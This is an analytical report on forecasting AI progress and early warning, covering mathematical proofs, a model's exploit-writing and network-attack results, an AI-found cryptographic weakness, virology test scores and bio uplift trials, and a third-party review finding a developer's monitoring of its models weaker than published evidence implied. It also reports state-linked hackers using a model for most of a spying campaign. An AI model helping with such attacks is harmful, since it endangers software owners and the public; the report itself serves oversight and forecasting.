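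Progress was much less surprising outside mathematics. Ajeya Cotra (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scored ten predictions she had made that January. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, but progress in logistics and video roughly matched them, and AI systems were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

### The wild card that came true

Wild card thinking had included this kind of event long before. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier many computer scientists would have listed AI solving Millennium problems among the signs that it was time to panic. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a dated record, unlike Aaronson's recollection. According to Williams, it describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so.

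Bostrom's scenario describes an event that anyone could recognise, which is rare for a wild card, but it gives no date. To get a warning from it, someone would have had to reason that an AI would probably win olympiad gold and then settle less famous open problems before proving the Riemann hypothesis. The first step came in July 2025, 16 months before the proof, and the second in May 2026, six months before it.

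### What it would have taken to catch these results

For MATH in 2021, the forecasters needed to allow for an untried method. They could have given 80% to slow progress with existing methods and 20% to a new method that raised the score to between 30% and 60%. The central forecast would still have been low, but the range would have included the result. They could have based the 20% on how often scores on other new tests had jumped within a year or so. A weak signal, such as the first papers on step-by-step solutions, would then have been a reason to raise that probability.

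Weak signals were most useful as reasons to revise a forecast between rounds. Trend extrapolation became useful once a method had produced a few scores, as it had for the 2025 survey.

Outsiders could not have had much warning of the Navier-Stokes proof. OpenAI began training the model in late August 2026 and set it to work on all six remaining Millennium problems on 1 September, after rumours that other people had solved two of them. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours. Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

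Outsiders could have forecast the type of result, though. The Manifold prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* used a fixed list of problems. It counted a proof from the day it appeared, provided mathematicians later accepted it, which avoided the delays of journals and prize committees. In December 2025 the market gave a 13% chance of success before 2027. By April 2026, before any of that year's famous results, the estimate had risen to 29%. Only about two dozen people had taken part, but the estimate moved in the right direction.

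After the unit distance result in May, a scanner could have written: "Before the end of 2027, an AI system will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and a computer will check the proof." That would have given journal editors more than three months before the Riemann proof to decide how to review proofs written as code. The Riemann proof arrived as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper to explain it.

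## Hacking, cryptography and biology, 2023 to 2026: warning of dangerous capabilities

A late warning about the Riemann hypothesis did little harm, but a late warning matters more for a dangerous capability, an AI ability that could help cause severe harm, such as finding software flaws or aiding work on biological weapons. Companies can take months to repair software and years to replace encryption. In hacking, outsiders had about two years of public test results before the most important advance. In cryptography, they had a few months of evidence, and in biology, the key scores came out only after experts had made their forecasts.

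### Signs of AI hacking before April 2026

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. Most of the early public evidence was about finding flaws.

| Date | Result | When outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | University of Illinois researchers get GPT-4 to exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when it has a description of each, and 7% when it does not | At once |
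| August 2024 | Systems in a US government contest find 22 planted flaws | At once |
| November 2024 | Google's Big Sleep finds an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program | At once |
| April 2025 | A model completes one of the British government's expert-level hacking tasks for the first time | By December 2025 |
| August 2025 | Systems in the contest's final find 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones; Google reports 20 more flaws from Big Sleep | At once |
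| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its model Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign | At once |
| February 2026 | British government testers estimate that progress has sped up | After April 2026 |

The contest was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in August 2023. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, so they could count how many each system missed as well as how many it found. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws, which weakened the objection that AI might find only the sort people plant in contests.

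Big Sleep had already shown this on a small scale. Google's researchers believed the SQLite flaw it found was the first public example of an AI system finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of its type in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. One flaw is little evidence of reliability, but nine months later Google had 20 more from Big Sleep.

Official watchers paid attention to this subject, though they had overlooked neural networks before 2012. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked hacking ability since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and later built simulated company networks.

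### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One of the flaws was 27 years old. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

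The change was greatest in writing exploits. The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. On another test, with about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, it took complete control of ten fully updated targets, while the two earlier models in the comparison took complete control of none.

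Over 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so outsiders could not check most of them. Professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent British assessment, reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

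The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

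### When an outsider could have forecast it

AISI measures progress by the length of hacking task that a model can complete, using the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete tasks of 16 minutes with 80% reliability. If the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

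L = 16 minutes × 2^(t/d)

The table applies this formula to AISI's two estimates of the doubling time.

| Estimate made in | Doubling time | Task length in April 2026 | Eight-hour tasks expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 27 minutes | Around the start of 2029 |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 39 minutes | Around September 2027 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take experts more than eight hours. Trend extrapolation on this measure would therefore have been wrong by more than a year, even with the faster estimate. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and the institute had few human timings for the longest tasks.

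As with AlexNet, the size of the break depends on the scale, and on another scale the error is much smaller. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone extending that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026.

A careful outsider could have written in August 2025: "By the end of 2026, an AI system will find and exploit unknown flaws in several major operating systems or browsers with little human help." By then, AI had found unknown flaws in real software and had exploited known ones, so the remaining step was to combine the two. The forecast would have scored well for naming and specificity, and its lead time would have been eight months. A forecast made after Big Sleep's first result would have had a lead time of 17 months,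 but with only one real flaw as evidence.

The forecaster would have had reasons for doubt. In March 2026 Anthropic still wrote that its best public model was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The statement was accurate, but the company was about to surpass that model. Forecasters had also underestimated progress on the hacking test Cybench during 2025, partly because they had not extended the trend in its earlier scores.

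A scanner who kept separate records for finding and exploiting flaws would have seen that exploit writing was the ability to watch. Two successes in several hundred attempts show that a model can sometimes do the task, though they are easy to dismiss as failure. The GPT-3 arithmetic scores had also stayed near zero before rising steeply. If AISI had published its February estimate earlier, outsiders would have learned two months before the announcement that progress was speeding up, though not by how much.

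Some organisations had more notice. Anthropic's researchers had been testing the model for about a month. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They must also have known something beforehand, since they joined its repair programme on the day of the announcement. A small company with the same flaws in its software had no such notice.

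### The attack on HAWK

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that should be too hard for an attacker to solve. A programmer can use a sound method incorrectly, and AI systems had been finding such mistakes for some time. A flaw in the mathematics is more serious, because it affects every program that uses the method, even those that use it correctly.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reported a flaw of this second type in HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, which could one day break most signature methods now in use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found and checked an improved attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

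The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by 200 to 800 times. The faster attack is still completely impractical and does not affect the full cipher. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

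### Whether HAWK was a weak signal

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the algorithms' mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for resisting quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms.

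| Date | Development | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic shares its attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers |
| Before 28 July | Anthropic circulates advance copies of its results | US government and industry partners |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the HAWK attack | Everyone |
| Withheld | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in algorithms now in use | The companies, then the US government |
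| By 2 December | Officials or companies brief others privately | Some technology companies |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster change of encryption and mentions recent discoveries by AI companies | Everyone |
| 5 December | The two companies describe the discoveries in general terms | Everyone |

The HAWK attack was a weak signal of the December news, but a reader in July could have found good reasons to discount it. Candidate standards often fail, and Anthropic itself mentioned SIKE, an earlier candidate that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack did not work on other methods, and algorithms in wide use had survived much more scrutiny.

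The useful information was how little expertise, time and money the attack had taken. The researcher who worked with the model was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography. According to Anthropic, models had failed to break the most basic ciphers a year earlier and were now finding flaws that experts had missed. Because the capability is improving so quickly and each result costs only $100,000, successful attacks are unlikely to remain limited to candidate schemes that nobody uses.

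In its July article, the company also came close to describing the later event. It warned that ciphers in use might contain weaknesses that language models would soon find, and asked what researchers should do if a model broke something that mattered immediately. Readers could not tell then, and still can't, whether the company was making a forecast or already had a promising result, because the dates of the discoveries are secret.

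The OECD's database of AI incidents did pick up the signal. Its entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), has the same date as Anthropic's announcement. The entry's automatically written summary mentions possible "future security risks". It scores well for speed but poorly for specificity, because it doesn't specify which type of algorithm to worry about or when.

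On 29 July a scanner could have written: "Within a year, an AI company will report a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic algorithm that is now in wide use." The lead time would have been about 18 weeks if measured to the NSA's advisory or the joint statement, but it may have been close to zero if measured to the discoveries themselves. Nobody appears to have published a probability for such an event beforehand, so a strict tester can't call it a surprise.

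Outsiders would have needed a regularly repeated test to forecast it earlier, but a suitable test appeared only eight days before the HAWK news. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that university researchers and Anthropic released on 20 July. Each of five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve full-strength ones. A single set of scores can't show a trend, but if researchers had released the test a year earlier and repeated it with each new model, outsiders could have watched the ability rise from almost nothing.

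Eighteen weeks is short when replacing encryption can take a large organisation years. Fortunately, people already had a reason to start because of quantum computers. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. A scanner who noticed HAWK therefore needed only to recommend doing planned work sooner, starting with a list of where an organisation uses the older algorithms. Willison (2026) quotes a cryptographer who said the day after the HAWK news that if AI was going to become good at breaking codes, the best time was during a change to new ones.

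### How secrecy misled readers in December

The NSA's advisory gave so little detail that informed readers had to guess the reason for it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to papers that Anthropic had released earlier that week. Those papers slightly weakened Anthropic's long-term confidence in the mathematics of the two new standards that the NSA wanted people to adopt. On 5 December the companies said that their secret findings were unrelated to the papers.

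The guess was reasonable given the public evidence, but it could have led to a harmful decision. A manager who believed the new standards were the ones at risk might have delayed adopting them, against the NSA's advice.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) includes a reaction to the announcement from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince posted that his company had received a briefing but could not give details, and told people to assume a risk to anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of methods. For three days his post was a better guide than the official text. A scanner could have found it easily, but would have had to decide whether to trust one executive who could not show his evidence.

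Keeping the methods secret was probably still the right choice, because publishing them would have helped attackers before defenders could change their systems. The NSA also warned that adversaries were storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so even a weakness that is only theoretical now could eventually expose that data. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how serious a finding is, which makes the warning easier to ignore.

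### Biology: a forecast that was out of date within months

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Most respondents expected AI to reach this level only after 2030.

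In April 2025, SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio later compared o3 with teams of experts and concluded that it had matched the level in the forecast. This happened within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the surveyed experts had predicted, so it was a clear surprise.

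The question mattered because of the experts' other answers. Their median estimate of the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. They raised it to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Over ten years at a constant rate, that is the difference between about 3% and 14%:

1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14

The main failure seems to have been in surveillance. When SecureBio published its results, they included a model from October 2024 that had answered about a third of the questions correctly, more than the average virologist. That model was on sale before the survey began. Its score would not have settled the question, because beating one virologist is easier than matching a strong team, but anyone who had seen it would have struggled to put the date beyond 2030.

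OpenAI also gave a hint in February 2025, when it wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A scanner who took this seriously could have forecast the test result about two months ahead, or six months ahead with the October 2024 scores. Someone needed to run the test on existing models and show forecasters the results before asking them for dates, which would have taken days.

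### Whether the biology scores meant real help

A model's high score on written questions does not show that a person using it could do the laboratory work. The strongest evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks like those required for work with viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

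| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the task with the largest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% |

These percentages for the core series correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Active Site later analysed all the tasks together and estimated that AI raised the success rate by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

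A study of written and computer-based biology tasks, published at about the same time, found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate as those without it. The contrast suggests that practical skill was still an obstacle in mid-2025 and that the virology test measured knowledge better than it measured danger. So the experts' increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may have been too large for the models of that time.

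The trial may be less informative about later models, because companies had already replaced the models it used when Active Site published it in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement from that October in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps people. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's results with Active Site's. His statement is still a reason to repeat the public trial with current models.

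A test that takes days and a trial that takes months suit different stages of a response. The score on the virology test in April 2025 was a good reason to begin a trial. Its results could then help people decide whether expensive precautions were justified, if they arrived before the next generation of models.

### Capability tests as signals

In all three fields, the best early evidence came, or could have come, from giving the same tasks to successive models. Such a test can reveal an ability before anyone uses it to do harm. It also avoids a weakness of the JRC's method, which depends on how many papers researchers write about a subject. Scanners have to decide in advance which ability to test, but hacking and biological weapons were obvious choices.

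Tests have a limited range, though. The longest task in AISI's standard set takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that could do 12-hour tasks and one that could do 100-hour tasks would both score close to 100%. When AISI did not limit how much text each model could process, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a task length. Epoch AI found that some people had thought Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because both scored close to the maximum on older tests.

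The same difficulty arises in software and AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. A scanner should therefore treat near-maximum scores on a test as a warning, and ask for harder tasks before the next model arrives.

The result also depends on which version the testers receive and how much computing they allow. AISI first found that Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in three of ten attempts and never completed a second network. A newer version of the same model completed the first network six times and the second three times. A record of only the model's name and first score would not have shown this improvement.

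Companies sometimes publish a test result before they release a model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its forthcoming Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first. Such notice is useful, but the company chooses the threshold, the test and when to announce the result.

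### How far outsiders can check

Scanners can't test a model they don't have access to. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers this model under the name "Model 2", so readers could at least learn that it existed. The report also lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a company changes its thresholds, a scanner has to check whether a new result reflects a change in the model or in the threshold.

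METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had better access than the public. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

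The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the low risk depends on limited capabilities, the conclusion could be out of date with the next model.

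Examples left out of the published report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scanner who read only the published report would have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers could correct this impression, but they had not run the models or inspected the monitoring themselves.

Anthropic gave METR much more information for its next assessment, which covered how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, but the public still saw little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state which of them relied on removed material, but outsiders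 had to trust its judgement because they could not check it.

They also learned of the conclusions late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published that view on 5 November, just over 16 weeks later.

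Outside scanners can at least record delays in disclosure. Mythos Preview's hacking ability stayed private for about a month, and the HAWK attack for at least four weeks. If these delays are getting longer, a scanner should assume that the best unreleased models are further ahead of the published scores, and predict earlier dates in any forecast based on those scores.

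## Early-warning designs since 2021, and whether warnings lead to action

By late 2026, horizon scanners could find useful evidence about AI in contest results, capability tests and company announcements, but they had to know which to follow. Since 2021, researchers have designed ways to choose among these sources, governments have run exercises on possible AI futures, and US states have made companies disclose more. Whether any of this reduces harm depends on what people do with the warnings.

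### Artificial Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed looking for early warning signs in AI, much as coal miners used canaries to detect bad air. They argued that surveys about when AI will reach some level give little guidance on what to watch in the meantime. Projects that track AI progress follow many measures but don't work out which matter most.

The method starts with an event that people want to be warned about. The organisers ask experts from several fields what stands in its way, asking each only about what they know. For example, they would ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limit becomes a milestone.

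The experts then draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. The experts settle disagreements by discussion or, if that fails, by voting. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, plus any bottleneck that can't be bypassed.

As an invented example, suppose the event is an AI system running a small online shop for a month without help. The table leaves out arrows to the event itself.

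| Milestone | What it directly unlocks | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Read long documents reliably | Remember past work; answer complaints | 2 |
| Remember past work | Plan a month ahead; negotiate with suppliers; answer complaints; predict sales | 4 |
| Plan a month ahead | Negotiate with suppliers | 1 |
| Negotiate with suppliers | Nothing else | 0 |
| Answer complaints | Nothing else | 0 |
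| Predict sales | Nothing else | 0 |

Memory is the canary here, but the choice is fragile. If each of its four arrows has a 70% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, there is only a 65% chance that at least three are right. A scanner who counted indirect effects would watch reading instead, because reading leads directly or indirectly to all five other milestones and memory to only four. Reading would give an earlier but less specific warning. The arrows also have no dates, so the map doesn't show how much time people would have to prepare after a warning.

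### Whether the canaries came before the jumps

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with earlier interviews in which 25 experts had described the limits of machine learning. The event was AI that matches an average adult on the main abilities needed for economically relevant work. The two researchers drew the map themselves, called it "far from definitive", and suggested three canaries:

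- representations that split information into abstract parts, which a system can recombine;
- flexible memory, which a system can store, retrieve and update for new tasks;
- the use of concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

They expected flexible memory to make continual learning possible, among other things. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that many AI systems had memory functions by June 2026 but still lacked a natural way to keep learning from experience. The large advances in mathematics and hacking therefore came without one of the main abilities this canary was supposed to make possible.

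The first canary may have done better. The map placed better representations before mathematical reasoning, and language models may well have learned such representations during training. But the map included no test for them, so nobody could have known when the canary had been triggered. All three canaries score poorly for specificity.

The method can also miss progress that comes from scaling up existing AI techniques, because it relies on experts to identify what those techniques can't do. Much of the progress from GPT-3 onwards came from applying existing techniques with far more data and computing. One milestone on the map was "scalability", the ability to learn more without disproportionately more data and computing. Companies made much of their progress without reaching that milestone, by paying for the extra computing.

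A second illustration, about manipulating voters, matches later events better. Cremer and Whittlestone supposed that people who run online influence campaigns would name bots' poor conversation as an obstacle, since targets often stop replying once they realize they are talking to one. ChatGPT, which could hold a convincing conversation, came out 21 months after the article. The obstacle was an assumption made for the illustration, so this is not a successful forecast, but it suggests that the method works better for a narrow event, where people can say exactly what is holding them back.

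Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low bar for choosing canaries, because they consider a missed warning worse than some wasted monitoring. This is reasonable as long as the only response is to follow another set of test scores. They also acknowledge that a good map of milestones could help researchers reach those milestones sooner.

### What AI adds to scanning

In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested software that sorts documents for scanners who have already chosen a subject. The test took place at Britain's NIHR Innovation Observatory, which scans for new health technologies. An analyst marks a few relevant documents, and the program moves the most similar ones to the top, comparing documents much as the JRC's software did. The analyst reads those and marks more, and the program sorts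 the rest again.

Schmidt and colleagues replayed 12 data sets from finished scans and four collections of research papers. They estimated that analysts could have found 95% of the relevant documents while skipping about 65% of the reading. But in a live scan, analysts don't know how many relevant documents exist, so they can't tell when they have found 95%. With a cautious statistical rule for when to stop, the share skipped fell to about 20%.

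The saving also varied greatly between scans. The figures below correct for what an analyst would save by reading in random order.

| Scan | Basic program | With a language model added |
|---|---|---|
| AI technologies, from clinical trial records | 56% | 76% |
| Health screening, from news | 35% | 49% |
| Quantum technologies, from news | 0.3% | 29% |
| Rare and repurposed medicines, from trial records | 7% | 3% |

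The medicines scan failed because the records lacked facts analysts needed to decide. The quantum scan is more informative about weak signals. Analysts had marked 254 articles as relevant, and 86 were about distant, speculative or only indirectly related uses. When Schmidt and colleagues stopped counting those 86 as relevant, the saving with a language model rose from 29% to 50%.

The program was therefore worst at finding the articles closest to weak signals. An analyst who stopped after finding 95% of the 254 articles would miss about 13, and most of those would probably be vague. A second program, which collects the news, has a similar bias. It ranks articles by their position in Google's results and then by how many of the team's searches found them, so an odd article that matches only one search tends to rank near the bottom.

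However, the news program keeps the articles that analysts reject and records which search found each one, so analysts can return to those articles if they later learn they missed a technology. A tester could also follow up the rejected articles, which isn't possible with the published lists of most earlier scans.

All these results are about faster reading. Schmidt and colleagues compared the program's ranking with one analyst's choices on each scan, so a perfect score would only mean that the program had matched that analyst's judgement. They did not check which technologies later became important.

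The evidence that AI improves judgement is weaker. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, reviewed possible uses of AI at each stage of a scan and concluded that people still had to set the scan's aims and check the AI's output. In April 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot for weak signals of disease outbreaks. It suggested fever cases in emergency departments, mosquito activity and bird deaths, which any health agency would already know about. When they asked for signs that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak, it gave nearly the same answer. Models have improved greatly since then, so somebody should repeat the test.

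Practitioners report a similar pattern. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes a survey, run with the OECD, of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. About two-thirds used AI in their work. Users cited time savings far more often than better quality or scope (39% against 7%), and their most common complaint was unreliable or shallow output. Some said AI handled low-probability signals poorly because it draws on existing knowledge. These are opinions about tools, and a proper test would compare warnings from teams that used AI with warnings from similar teams that did not.

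Faster reading would have helped the scanners who missed the contest results before 2012, but it would have done little to improve the JRC's 2021 list, because the analysts had already found the neural-network signals and decided to leave them out.

### AI futures that governments imagined

In 2023 the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would be and who would have access to it, and gave each two extremes, which produced 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

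The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) also lists wild cards, which officials can use to test their plans. In one, people become less sociable because AI meets their social needs. In another, a movement of people gives up AI services for the sake of privacy and independence.

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, assessed 35 events and circumstances that the country might need to prepare for. The technology site MobileSyrup lists the top ten with estimates of how many years away each was, such as four for cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure and six for "Artificial intelligence runs wild".

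| Imagined development | Exercise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download highly capable models | UK | Largely happened; by mid-2026 such models were about three months behind the best closed ones |
| Attackers make wide use of AI | UK | Partly happened; hackers used Claude for most of a spying campaign in 2025 |
| AI progress disappoints investors | UK | Has not happened |
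| AI makes people less sociable | UK | Too vague to score, because no level of change is given |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | Canada | Not due until about 2028 |
| AI "runs wild" | Canada | Too vague to score |

The British team meant its scenarios to differ, so the failure of "AI Disappoints" doesn't count against the set. The developments that did happen were worth preparing for, but by 2023 attackers were already using AI and downloadable models existed. The exercise was better at identifying trends that would continue than at anticipating something new.

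Officials had the scenarios in 2023, but the government did not publish them until April 2025. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used them widely to test policies. This is evidence that officials paid attention, although a policy that changed as a result would be stronger evidence.

The office published new scenarios in June 2026. In the slowest, AI in 2030 is still "limited at producing novel insights". That description was out of date within five months, at least in mathematics, when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. A department that uses the slow scenario as its cautious case should therefore update it first.

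The evidence behind the new scenarios also contains two inconsistent figures. It says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. But it also says that, for software tasks completed about half the time, the length rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Someone who started from 4 minutes and used the seven-month figure would have expected only about 40 minutes by February 2026.

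### Triggers

A trigger is a measurable result, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. AI companies call their version a capability threshold. A company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, tests new models for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. The main argument for triggers is that they weaken Ansoff's power filter, because people choose the response before they have a product to launch, when they have less to lose by admitting a problem.

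A trigger is useful only if meeting it would change what people believe. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how their estimates would change if AI passed certain tests by 2027.

The measure of progress was effective compute, which accounts for both extra computing and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

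| Supposed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects would make a fairly good trigger, because the result would bring the groups much closer together. Both groups thought that beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would reveal little. Many of them already expected AI to do so by 2027. Probability theory supports this view, because for any result:

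P(acceleration | result) ≤ P(acceleration) / P(result)

Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance and the RE-Bench result a 90% chance can't raise their estimate for acceleration above 8.9% after seeing that result. If they had given the result only a 20% chance, they could raise their estimate to as much as 40%. A company that wants an informative trigger should therefore choose a result that many people doubt will happen soon.

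The superforecasters and experts agreed about the test but still disagreed about the danger. The superforecasters put the chance of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times as fast. These figures are rough because there were only 18 participants, but they suggest that people need to agree on the action as well as the threshold, since a test result alone won't settle what to do.

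Companies also choose their own tests and thresholds, and outsiders may learn only months later that a model has probably crossed a threshold, as the recent cases at Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

### What the new state laws reveal

Three American states have begun to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

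A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These duties mostly concern policies and incidents. A framework describes how a company will test its models, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. The company doesn't have to use either to tell the public that an unreleased model has just gained a new ability.

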